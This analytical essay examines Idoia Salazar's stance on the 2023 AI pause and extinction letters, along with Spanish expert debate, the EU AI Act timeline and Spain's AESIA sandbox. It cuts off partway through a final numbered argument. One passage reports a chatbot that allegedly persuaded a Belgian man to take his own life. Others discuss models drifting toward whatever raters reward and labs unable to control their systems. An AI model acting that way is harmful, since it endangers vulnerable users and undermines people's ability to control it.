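# Idoia Salazar's response to the 2023 open letters calling for an AI pause

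## The two letters of 2023 and the debate in the Spanish press

Idoia Salazar is a Spanish journalist and university professor who founded and presides over OdiseIA, the Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence. Two public appeals about advanced AI drew worldwide attention in 2023. An open letter in March called for laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months, and a one-sentence warning about human extinction followed in May. Salazar does not appear to have commented on the March letter by name, so her view of it can only be inferred from what she said about regulation, human oversight and the use of AI.

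In November 2023, Sales (2023) asked six Spanish specialists three questions for *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA*, in the magazine *Telos*. None of the questions was about pausing AI development. Salazar answered that companies were betting on AI because "not using it is not an option". She wanted regulatory efforts to grow as the technology evolved, and she ranked human oversight (arrangements that let a person check, correct or stop what a system does) among the main ethical challenges.

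Salazar's career has focused on AI governance. According to her World Economic Forum profile, *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia*, she teaches at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid, specialises in the ethics and regulation of AI, and has worked with the Spanish government on its supervised trials of AI regulation and on the design of AESIA, the national supervisory agency. She is co-founder and co-chief executive of Raight.ai, which works on responsible AI projects. OdiseIA began on 17 September 2019 as an independent non-profit association of companies, universities, institutions and individuals. Fundación Pablo VI, whose director general joined its board, described it at the launch as the first observatory of its kind in Spain. By October 2026, OdiseIA (2026) described an organisation named OdiseIA4Good as the observatory's evolution, with Salazar as president and chief executive.

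### What the pause letter asked for

The March letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Institute staff wrote the letter, dated 22 March 2023, in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. When Fortune (2023) reported on it a week later, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

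*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, mainly asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

The signatories asked for less than many readers thought. El Mundo, one of Spain's main newspapers, reported that thousands of experts wanted to halt research for six months. The signatories had written that they wanted only a step back from the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not a pause on AI development in general. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), which the Institute published on 31 March, added that products already on the market could stay there, so ChatGPT would have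 kept running during the pause.

The six months had a purpose. Laboratories and independent experts were to write a shared set of safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance, so that any system built to them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to work with policymakers on a longer list:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
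- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

The signatories placed the burden of proof on developers. They argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They held that developers should build powerful systems only once there is good reason for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that the confidence required should rise with the size of the possible effects.

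### What the extinction statement asked for

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement. The signatories, named in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), agreed only that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause or name any model, threshold or law. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble more than twice as long explained that the Center kept the statement short to open up discussion, because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

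The extinction statement was so thin that it could attract people whose work the March letter would have paused for six months. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, which did not commit them to training fewer models. Bengio and Russell signed both documents.

Agreement with one document is therefore weak evidence of agreement with the other. Someone could consider extinction a serious risk but think a six-month pause pointless, while a person who found talk of extinction absurd might still want the laboratories to stop for other reasons, such as disinformation or the release of untested products. Several of the scientists who signed the pause letter and spoke to the Spanish press gave reasons much closer to the second position.

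### Would a pause help?

Terrasa (2023), in *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, a three-page report in El Mundo on 4 April, asked whether it was even minimally feasible to pause research everywhere at the same time, and whether doing so for barely half a year would be any use. Feasibility depends on whether every laboratory would stop and whether anyone could tell, while usefulness depends on what the world would gain if they all did. A pause could therefore be feasible without being useful, or the reverse.

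José Ignacio Latorre, who wrote the book *Ética para máquinas* ("Ethics for Machines"), objected that a pause would not be useful. He told El Mundo that he shared the worry about a brutal technical advance reaching a society that lacked the education for it and whose legal system was not ready. But he said that slowing scientific development could not be the answer, and called for faster lawmaking, continued ethical supervision and action against whatever was not right.

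The list is sensible, and most of it is also in the pause letter. Latorre and the signatories disagreed about whether the law could catch up with a technology that keeps developing. Latorre gave no particular reason to think it could, and the record at that point was discouraging. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021 and was still debating it two years later.

Nuria Oliver, scientific director of the research centre ELLIS Alicante, used that same delay to argue against the letter. In *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, published in El País on 3 May, Oliver (2023) argued that nobody could develop a system of AI governance in six months when Europe had already spent more than two years on one regulation. Her point about timing is hard to dispute, and the Future of Life Institute had not disputed it. A month earlier, its staff had conceded that the governance measures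 would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They hoped that competing companies would use the time to coordinate on safety, and that the pause would help to channel political will. This claim is much weaker than the one Oliver attacked, and harder to test. The Institute's main evidence for it was that UNESCO had already used the letter to urge governments to move faster on AI ethics.

Oliver's larger complaint was that the letter directed concern towards a hypothetical uncontrollable AI and away from people whom existing systems already harm. She tied the letter to longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the very distant future. She called several issues "noticeably absent" from it, including the use of personal data without consent, poorly paid workers who label training data, algorithmic discrimination, the carbon footprint of large models, and the concentration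 of power in a few companies. The letter does omit data labellers, discrimination and carbon, but her claim is too strong for some of the other issues, since the signatories raised propaganda and untruth, asked for more transparent systems, and objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders".

Two academics in El Mundo criticised the letter's concern about superintelligence. Óscar Cordón, professor of AI at the University of Granada, compared worrying about superintelligence in 2023 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He also suspected that some of the corporations behind the letter were losing the research race. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, told Terrasa that the letter fitted a transhumanist exaggeration of AI and that he did not expect AI to become superintelligent. If they were right, the most dramatic reason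 for a pause falls away, but other reasons remain. A model need not be superintelligent to flood the internet with convincing falsehoods, and a rival company's motives have no bearing on whether the safety protocols would have been worth writing.

The signatories who spoke to the press gave these same ordinary reasons. Ulises Cortés, who directs a research group on high-performance AI at the national supercomputing centre in Barcelona, told El Mundo that the quality of truth was about to fall very fast, with enormous harm to critical thinking and democracy. He compared the situation to a Spanish Elon Musk leaving a thousand uncertified cars around Madrid for anyone to drive without a licence, even children. People would think that dangerous, he said, and exactly this was happening on the internet.

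Cortés's comparison is a good one, but it supports certification and licensing rather than the pause he endorsed. The cars in his story are already on the street, and the pause would have left them there and stopped only the building of faster ones. In the same report, Cristina Urdiales, a researcher in robotics and AI at the University of Málaga, asked for at least a seal of certification, which bananas from the Canary Islands have and AI systems do not.

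Carles Sierra, director of the AI research institute of Spain's national research council, told the Spanish news agency EFE why he had signed the letter, in a report carried by Chile's El Mercurio de Antofagasta. He denied that the letter was catastrophist. Companies that had invested a great deal of money were fighting over the largest slice of the cake, he said, and were showing too little prudence. Sierra compared AI with medicine, where regulators take years to approve a drug and require three phases of clinical trials first. AI companies, he said, were releasing a new version to everybody every month. The comparison suits the letter better than the one with cars, because drug trials come before release and the burden of proof falls on the maker.

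Yet Sierra also told EFE, "I don't agree with banning, but I do with regulating." He wanted a worldwide code of conduct for AI and was in touch with Russell about how to bring one about. Sierra signed the letter, while Latorre, who also favoured regulation, rejected the pause. Support for regulation was common ground in Spain in 2023, so Salazar's support for it does not show whether she favoured or opposed the pause.

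### Could anyone carry it out?

The sceptics had the stronger argument on feasibility. Coeckelbergh doubted that a moratorium made sense, since people would know how to get round it. He preferred independent audits, a solid regulatory framework and more public investment in independent research on AI's ethical and political effects. Guillermo Simari, an Argentine professor of AI, told El Mundo that it is very hard to be ethical when others are not, and Terrasa observed that neither the United States nor China seemed willing to concede anything. Oliver added that OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4 that nobody outside the company could say what would count as more powerful.

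The Future of Life Institute had replies to most of these objections. It argued that very few companies could train such models, so only they would need to agree to a pause. The pause could apply to every training run above a certain amount of total computation, which is a fair proxy for a model's power. Six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The laboratories might also welcome a joint commitment, since each kept training partly for fear of the others.

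The computing threshold answers Oliver's point, at least in principle. It also weakens an objection from one of the letter's signatories, the MIT physicist Pablo Jarillo-Herrero. He told EFE that humanity has never been very good at containing unwanted technologies and that AI would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because anyone with a few computers can use it. Although that is true of using AI, training a successor to GPT-4 took far more than a few computers. Jarillo-Herrero expected only modest benefits from the moratorium. He said that, "if it happens", it might help governments to understand the dangers and give the leading companies time to think about countering them.

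Coeckelbergh's worry about evasion is harder to answer. The signatories wanted a verifiable pause but named nobody to verify it. Their fallback, a government moratorium, would have required several rival states to act together, and faster than the European Union had acted alone. The Institute's historical precedent does not help much here. Biologists did halt experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and at the 1975 Asilomar conference they agreed on rules for resuming them safely. This is decent evidence that a pause can be useful, but most of those biologists were academics, and they were not competing to sell a product.

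The laboratories did not stop, and no government imposed the moratorium. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune first reported the letter, and none of them later announced a pause. Italy had blocked ChatGPT at the end of March, but over data protection, and the order concerned a product already in use. Musk later said he had not expected anyone to agree to the request. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it. Oliver's complaint about timing does not apply to the new demand, which has no six-month limit, but a prohibition would be much harder to enforce.

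In Spain, some of those closest to Salazar were more troubled by the alarm itself. Richard Benjamins, her colleague at OdiseIA, called for "a little Dutch sobriety" in Bifurcaciones' magazine issue *Inteligencia Artificial*, to which she also contributed.

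## What Salazar and her OdiseIA colleague wrote in 2023

Salazar's own article in that issue of *Bifurcaciones* was instead about whether a robot could love. There is also no known comment by her from 2023 on a moratorium or on human extinction. The closest evidence is this article and her answers in *Telos* a few months later. Benjamins did discuss both letters, but he was speaking for himself.

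### Salazar on machines that simulate feeling

Salazar began by writing that films have made people familiar with the idea of love between humans and machines, and have also given them prejudices about it. Her examples included David, the robot child in Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), who both expresses and demands love, and Samantha, the software in *Her* (2013), who becomes jealous and longs for a body. She then cited news about Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese man who had spent more than 17,000 euros on a wedding to Miku, a virtual singer who appears as a hologram. The company that owns the character had issued a certificate. She also cited Hanson Robotics' robot Sophia, which could show more than 60 kinds of feeling on its face.

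Salazar thought it hard to predict whether a machine would ever really feel anything. But she was definite that AI did not yet have feelings or emotions, although people could increasingly simulate them. She still held this view in December 2026, when Baena (2026), in *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA*, quoted her as saying that no AI loves you and that "it only calculates you".

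The end of the 2023 article is more relevant to the pause. Salazar saw considerable agreement that, whether or not machines come to have feelings and however autonomous they become, people would need rules for living alongside AI, new legislation and a specific ethics. One attraction of this position is that legislators can start work without knowing whether superintelligence is five years away or impossible.

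Salazar did not say when the rules had to be ready, so her conclusion was acceptable both to people who wanted the laboratories to wait for the new laws and to people who wanted them to carry on. She also did not address one of the signatories' questions, quoted by Terrasa, about whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace it. She expected a "hybrid society" of people and machines in the increasingly near future, and wrote about how to make it work well.

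### Benjamins's case against stopping everything

Benjamins is a co-founder of OdiseIA and, according to Global CIO Forum's *Dr. Idoia Salazar*, wrote the book *The Myth of the Algorithm* with Salazar. In 2023 he was chief responsible AI officer at Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company. He acknowledged that generative AI brought risks. He wrote that ChatGPT could quickly produce an enormous amount of disinformation, perhaps enough to influence elections. Its fabrications would do little harm to an expert, who could spot them, but could mislead a schoolchild writing about climate change.

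He then discussed three attempts to set limits: the pause letter, the extinction statement and the European Union's draft AI Act. Legislators had just added general-purpose models, then called foundation models, to the draft Act.

Benjamins began his reply with how language models work. Developers hide a word in a sentence and have the model predict it, repeatedly, until the model has learnt which words go together. (OpenAI trains its GPT models to predict the next word instead of a hidden one, but this difference doesn't affect his argument.) Benjamins wrote that ChatGPT therefore understands neither the question nor its own answer. It does not retrieve information, which explains why it makes things up and why what it makes up stays so close to the topic.

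The argument depends mainly on the next claim, that a statistical model of language, however large, has no intentions, consciousness or common sense and cannot reason or grasp cause and effect. People who fear it are attributing human characteristics to it. The consequences of generative AI therefore depend on the people and organisations that apply it. Some will do harm on purpose, even where many laws forbid it. Large companies instruct their systems to make money, an aim Benjamins considered legitimate, but may do harm as a side effect.

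Benjamins argued that companies that discover such harm should avoid it or at least reduce it, but that it would be much better to look for it beforehand. He called this responsible use by design. Before applying a system in a particular field, an organisation asks what damage the system could do to people, society or the planet. The GSMA, an association of mobile operators, had drawn up a questionnaire for this. Benjamins welcomed that more organisations were thinking this way. He rejected turning to science-fiction films and deciding to "stop everything".

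Benjamins wrote that nobody could say with scientific certainty whether a disaster was coming. He denied that human traits emerge from sufficiently large models, but called this just one more opinion. Others held the opposite view. The British computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom Benjamins named among the supporters of the extinction statement, had left Google in early May to warn about AI more freely. IHU Unisinos' *Os principais criadores da IA alertam para o perigo de extinção* quotes him as saying that humans probably learn less efficiently than computers. Hinton expected AI to overtake human intelligence in five to 20 years.

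The claim that language models cannot reason has become harder to defend. In 2023 it was already difficult to reconcile with their ability to do many language tasks that had previously required specially trained systems, which Benjamins himself called a surprise. But even if he was right about all of it, and ChatGPT had no more intention than a calculator, his conclusion would not follow, because the signatories were worried about control, and a system without intentions can still be unpredictable.

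Several people in Terrasa's report made this point without claiming that machines have a will. Simari said there was no scientific knowledge of how the systems behave. Russell compared AI to the genie in the lamp, which does what people ask but gives them results they did not expect, so they use their third wish to undo the first two. This can happen without anyone being malicious. ChatGPT is also more than a record of which words go together, because OpenAI trained it on people's ratings of its answers. That training pushes it towards whatever the raters reward, whether or not anyone really wanted it.

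Terrasa also mentioned a young man in Belgium who had taken his own life after weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot, which Coeckelbergh said had persuaded him to do it. Benjamins could fairly reply that people should answer for a product they made and released to the public. But nothing in the report suggests that anyone was using the chatbot to do harm. If humans are the cause, a court knows whom to hold responsible, but that doesn't show they were in control of what they had built.

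The gap widens once a system can act as well as write. A chatbot's false sentence has no effect until somebody believes it, but a program that can send messages or run code can have effects directly. Benjamins was writing about ChatGPT as it was in mid-2023, and putting the user at the centre was reasonable for a program that only produced text. But it is a poor basis for a general rule about more powerful models, the only ones the pause would have affected.

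His alternative, responsible use by design, has a similar limit. It suits a bank that is considering a model for loan decisions, since the bank knows what the model is for and whom it might hurt. But a laboratory training a general-purpose model does not know most of the model's eventual uses, and a company like Telefónica applies the questionnaire after the training is over.

A laboratory could ask itself the same questions before it starts. If it could not answer them, it would be sensible to wait, which is very close to what the signatories wanted when they asked for confidence in a system's effects before anyone builds it. Benjamins's principle therefore permits a pause. He differed from the signatories mainly in letting each organisation judge for itself, without obliging the others to wait. The phrase "Stop everything" makes this difference sound larger than it was. He had introduced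 the letter as a call to pause all generative AI systems, and only then explained, correctly, that it concerned models more powerful than GPT-4.

### Did Salazar share the argument?

Her *Bifurcaciones* article contains none of it. She later came close to one of its premises in an article for Innovaspain's *Anuario de la Innovación en España*, written after August 2024. She wrote that the danger is how humans use AI, not AI in itself, "at least for now".

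Benjamins based his case on what a language model is, whereas Salazar allowed that the danger might one day lie in the machine. In the same article, she attributed a less positive side of AI to the technology's ability to make decisions, in a sense, and carry them out autonomously. She explained that AI, as software, cannot put a decision in an ethical context as a human can. She therefore saw part of the problem in the system itself, where Benjamins had seen almost none of it. It is unknown whether she also shared his conclusion about stopping.

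### Regulating while the technology develops

In answers published in *Telos* in November 2023, she told Sales that AI was advancing exponentially and would continue to, with much research and investment behind it. She expected generative AI to spread at every level and bring a social revolution, whose effects would be positive only if people learned to cope with it. She also hoped for public data banks, so that small companies could use the technology as well as large ones.

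Salazar said people had recognised that "as the technology evolves" they must also put much more effort into competent rules that prevent its risks. In the meantime, she wanted every company to start adopting ethical criteria, which she expected to resemble what the AI Act would eventually require. The aim was proper use from the design stage, and she and Benjamins agreed on this.

The signatories of the pause letter wanted the same activities in a different order: laboratories would stop training, everyone concerned would agree on safety protocols, and training would resume under them. The main difference is in the period before the rules exist, when Salazar's approach would let laboratories keep training larger models and companies keep adopting them, each under its own ethical criteria. The signatories would let companies keep using existing models, but nobody would train a more powerful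 one.

Which order is better depends a good deal on the kind of harm. Salazar's list in *Telos* included discrimination from badly cleaned data, decisions that nobody can explain, machine-made text or images that people mistake for human work, weak cybersecurity, and the use of personal data without consent. These harms are serious, but a regulator who arrives late can still act, for example by ordering a company to correct a hiring system and compensate the applicants. Regulating along the way is defensible for harms like these, and a pause on larger models would have done little about systems already in use. Regulating along the way is much less defensible for a system that its makers cannot control, because there may be no chance to correct the first mistake. The signatories had that case in mind, and Salazar did not discuss it.

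Salazar said that AI can act autonomously and that humans always tend to trust it too much. She proposed combining technical measures with human oversight, above all where a system's action could affect fundamental rights. Her description of the problem is sound, but it implies that human oversight alone is a weak check, because a supervisor who trusts the machine too much will approve its mistakes. Much of the protection would have to come from the technical measures, which she did not specify.

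Salazar reported that more and more companies were willing to adopt ethical and regulatory standards once the AI Act came into force. In November 2023 it had not, so their willingness offered little protection during the proposed pause. She later disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Idoia Salazar*, an undated record of her views. Most were still at an early stage, she wrote, and often could not keep up with the technology's rapid expansion. She blamed a lack of widely accepted standards for assessing AI risk, a shortage of people who understand both AI and risk management, and a habit of underestimating the problem.

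Six months would not have trained many experts, but the signatories hoped to use the pause to write roughly the kind of accepted standards Salazar had in mind, though theirs were for laboratories and hers were for organisations in general. Her diagnosis therefore gives some support to the idea that extra time would have been useful. Her *Telos* answers suggest the opposite, because she seems to have assumed that regulators can do their work while the laboratories do theirs, in which case a halt gains little. She offered no evidence for this assumption, and a technology that advances exponentially is hard for legislators to keep up with.

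Some other respondents to the *Telos* questionnaire expressed more alarm than Salazar. Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI in Spain, said that he was more pessimistic than optimistic for the first time in his life and that generative AI had appeared at a bad moment. Jordi Torres, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, described a race to build ever more powerful systems and hoped that governments would prohibit some applications if necessary. Óscar Corcho, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Madrid, wanted good regulation that would not necessarily slow progress. Salazar's answers are closest to Corcho's, which suggests that she felt no great urgency about slowing development in late 2023, but the evidence is weak because the questions were so broad.

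Salazar's remark that companies do not have the option of not using AI is less relevant to the pause than it seems. It is about using AI, and a company could have adopted every model on the market while the laboratories waited. OdiseIA was still saying much the same in October 2026, in a press release that named her as spokesperson.

Salazar did not say in either text whether the laboratories could have been persuaded to wait. One could stretch her remark into an argument that if no company can risk doing without AI, no laboratory can risk falling behind by ceasing to improve it. That would be a good reason for a laboratory not to stop alone, but the signatories had asked them all to stop together.

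## The rules she preferred to a halt, and how they work

Salazar put her own work into regulation. Her World Economic Forum biography lists three public projects: AESIA, the supervised trials that the government calls a regulatory sandbox, and a national seal for AI. She also sits on a team of experts on regulation and governance at the European Parliament's AI observatory. These roles give her direct experience of the regulatory system, though they don't mean she helped write the AI Act.

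She also has a professional interest in it, through her responsible-AI company, Raight.ai, and through OdiseIA, which shared a public contract to develop the seal. This is a weak reason to suspect her of bias against a pause, since companies would still have needed help with the systems they were already running, but it is a better reason to look for independent evidence that the measures work.

### What the AI Act requires

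Legislators sorted AI mainly by use. They banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and put heavy duties on uses they considered high-risk. A company that sells a high-risk system must assess and reduce the system's risks, check its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Most other uses carry few duties beyond telling people they are dealing with a machine or looking at a synthetic image.

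Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, whatever they are for. Every developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute had also proposed a threshold based on training computation for the pause, and outside estimates put GPT-4 above the law's threshold.

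The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start at different times. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates, which include changes made in July 2026:

| Rules | Apply from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | National authorities |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
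| Transparency towards the public | 2 August 2026 | National authorities |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | National authorities |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | National authorities |

The changes come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year. They said that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. Some of the standards still do not exist, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that work on them was continuing.

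The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations against treating the delay as a broad pause on regulation. That is fair, since the other rules apply and legislators added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. But legislators also weakened a duty relevant to Salazar's worry that people trust machines too much. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to support their staff's learning, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

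The rules for the most powerful models, which were the pause letter's subject, already apply, but the high-risk duties do not yet. This timing is an odd fit with Salazar's priorities. She emphasised how people use AI, and the high-risk duties target several of the harms she listed in *Telos*, including discrimination and decisions that nobody can explain.

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are substantial for a company that wants to sell in Europe, but none expressly allows the Commission to halt a training run.

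### Spain's agency, seal and trial

The Spanish government moved quickly at first. The Boletín Oficial del Estado (2023), the official gazette, published AESIA's statute on 2 September 2023, giving the agency a legal basis within six months of the pause letter. Until the European rules applied, AESIA was to use seals of quality and responsibility to supervise companies that volunteered.

The national AI seal fits that plan. According to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2023), the economy ministry awarded the seal contract on 20 July 2023 to a consortium of OdiseIA and the consulting firm Deloitte. Their bid of €1,644,628 was the lower of two, and European funds helped pay for the contract. The government does not appear to have launched the seal. It was the closest thing in Spain to the certification mark Urdiales had wanted in April 2023, although,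 being voluntary, it would have covered only companies that chose to apply.

The Spanish government created the sandbox by decree in November 2023 but did not start it until April 2025 (Ministry for Digital Transformation, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas*, 2025). Participants first received training and advice on their legal obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked them against the AI Act. The sandbox ended on 12 June 2026. *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026) reports 44 applications and 11 systems that finished. The project cost about €4.3 million, according to a Spanish-language release from the ministry (2026).

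Participation was free, and companies could leave when they liked. SEDIA, the state secretariat in charge, promised a certificate of participation and an evaluation report to those who finished. Neither is a licence, and participants still had to obey the law of their own sector. The most useful product for everyone else is a set of 16 compliance guides. Valín's *New AESIA guidelines to support compliance with the AI Act* describes them as practical and non-binding. Companies have had access to them since December 2025, two years before the high-risk duties begin.

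The trial is decent evidence that willing companies can work through the requirements with help, but much weaker evidence that the requirements make AI safer, because the ministry's announcement gave no figures for faults found or harms prevented. The guides also concern high-risk uses, so they give little help to a laboratory trying to judge whether its next model will be controllable.

María González Veracruz, the secretary of state for AI, said at the closing event that "regulation is not a brake on innovation". The timetable is consistent with her claim, since AI companies released several generations of models in the 31 months between the decree and the ceremony. That delay supports Oliver's point about timing, but it also counts against Salazar's preference for regulating along the way.

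AESIA's full powers depend on a bill that the government approved on 26 May 2026. The Commission's timetable gave member states until August 2025 to name their authorities, so Spain, which presents itself as a pioneer in this field, proposed the law that names them almost ten months late. The Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026) contains the text and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments.

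Under the bill, AESIA would supervise most high-risk uses, the data protection agency would supervise biometric and border systems, and the judiciary's governing council would supervise systems used in the courts. Anyone could report a suspected breach through a single office at AESIA. The authorities could restrict or withdraw a dangerous system as a precaution, without first establishing an infringement. Failing to report a serious incident would be among the most serious offences. AESIA would also run a new sandbox to replace the pilot. The government left general-purpose models out of the bill because, under European law, only the Commission can supervise them.

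### A laboratory and a recruiter

Suppose a laboratory is about to train a model larger than GPT-4, and a recruitment firm is about to use an existing model to rank job applicants.

Under the pause letter, the laboratory would have waited at least six months, along with all its competitors, and then trained its model under whatever safety protocols they had managed to agree on. The pause would not have applied to the recruiter, which could have kept using its model even if the model had learned to mark down people with career gaps and so rejected more mothers than fathers.

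Under the AI Act, the laboratory may train its model. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the computing threshold, and it must meet the duties on testing and risk reduction if it puts the model on the European market. But the Act does not generally cover research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so a laboratory that keeps the finished model for its own use may have very few obligations to the Commission. Legislators likewise aimed the new ban on sexual images at what companies sell and how people use it, explaining in the Omnibus that the ban should not stop developers from building the technical capability.

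The recruiter's position is almost the reverse, because hiring is a high-risk use and a firm that puts a general-purpose system to such a use takes on the duties of a provider. It would have to look for this kind of bias, document how the system works and let a competent person override it. Providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance, without an outside certifier, and under the Spanish bill AESIA could inspect the result. If the model's developer had also built the ranking tool, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it instead.

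None of these high-risk duties applies to the recruiter before 2 December 2027. They may not fully apply afterwards, because the European Union left a grace period for older systems. A supplier that lawfully puts one unit of a hiring tool on the market before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without the new obligations as long as the design stays the same. Discrimination and data protection laws still protect rejected applicants. In Spain, a 2021 law also gives workers' representatives the right to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect access to employment.

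The AI Act is therefore much better suited to harms from a known use, where someone can identify the victim, the company responsible and the fault, than to a model that its makers cannot control. It addresses loss of control too, but its protection depends on the laboratory's tests revealing the danger and on the Commission having the skill to check those tests, so a legal duty to test does little if nobody knows how to test for loss of control.

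The main advantage of a pause is that it works without that knowledge. For the same reason, a pause solves little by itself. After six months the laboratory would train the model anyway, and doing so would be safer only if somebody had used the time to learn what to test for. The AI Act, by contrast, has no end date. A government could adopt both, and the recruiter's applicants would need the Act either way.

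### Companies that were not ready

Much of this system relies on companies' own risk management, and Salazar has said that most companies are not good at it. In an answer to MIT Sloan Management Review, she blamed missing standards, scarce experts and underestimated risks. She gave that answer before the AI Act entered into force, and no later than April 2024, when chatainews' blog post *Risk Management and AI* (2024) reproduced part of the article that quotes her.

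Most of the panel agreed with her. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*, 62% of the experts disagreed or strongly disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough. Ellen Nielsen, Chevron's chief data officer, said demand for AI risk experts was growing faster than supply. Ya Xu of LinkedIn added that many companies could not afford the resources and expertise. Benjamins, her colleague at OdiseIA, was more optimistic. He said many organisations were expanding their capabilities because of the coming law, though at very different speeds.

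Salazar's answer is hardest to reconcile with her proposal that companies adopt responsible-use frameworks before the law requires them. MIT Sloan Management Review similarly recommended that companies set general principles, invest in existing privacy and security tools, and begin without waiting for legislation. This is good advice for a company that takes the risks seriously. But if most companies underestimate the risks, most will also write frameworks that are too weak, and no outside authority is required to check them.

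Binding law is meant to fill this gap. Teemu Roos, a professor at the University of Helsinki, told the panel that companies would have to invest in complying with the AI Act, much as they did with Europe's data protection law in 2018. The threat of a fine should reduce some of the underestimation, and official standards would supply the accepted methods that Salazar found missing. The shortage of experts is harder to fix, because AESIA and the Commission need the same people as the companies they supervise.

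This reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now. European legislators have since postponed the high-risk duties, largely because the standards were late. A lack of standards was one of the shortages Salazar had found in companies, and the law was meant to correct it. Yasodara Cordova, a researcher at the identity company Unico IDtech, recalled that organisations began to manage privacy risks better only after nearly a decade of regulation. If AI takes as long, the improvement would begin in the early 2030s, counting from the Act's entry into force.

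Other panelists doubted that companies would try very hard. Simon Chesterman, a professor at the National University of Singapore, said the fear of missing out often prevails, and Tshilidzi Marwala, a United Nations under-secretary-general, thought companies had more incentive to maximise profit from AI than to address its risks. Fines can change those incentives once they apply, but the companies Salazar considered unprepared have until December 2027 to get ready for the high-risk duties, which gives them less reason to hurry.

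## Her answer to extinction warnings in 2026

On 19 September, Margarit (2026) asked in the Spanish press, in *Cuatro pistas para desencriptar la ola de pánico ante la inteligencia artificial*, whether AI was going to devastate humanity or people had entered a kind of collective psychosis. Statements by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, had set off the alarm.

Salazar's answer appeared the next day in Casado (2026), *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA* ("Humanity will disappear, but if it fails to make use of AI"). The headline repeats the warnings' prediction of extinction but gives a different cause, the failure to use AI. Salazar argued that the world cannot face global problems such as climate change and health crises without the best technologies.

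Other Spanish specialists tried to calm people down. Cristian Canton, a former head of AI at Meta who now leads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre, told del Castillo (2026), in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, that AI was "not going to kill us all" and that the real risk was misuse by people with bad intentions. *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that the director of AESIA, the agency Salazar had helped to design, denied that AI was running wild and asked for more transparency and responsibility. *Expertos ante una posible pérdida de control de la IA* (Europa Press, 2026) quoted experts who warned against both alarmism and indifference. Salazar's claim was bolder than any of these, because she said the mortal danger lay in doing without AI.

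### The argument step by step

To reach the headline from the reason Salazar gave, the argument has to run roughly as follows:

1. Climate change and health crises threaten humanity's survival.
2. The world cannot deal with them without the best technologies.
3. AI is one of those technologies, and nothing else can take its place.
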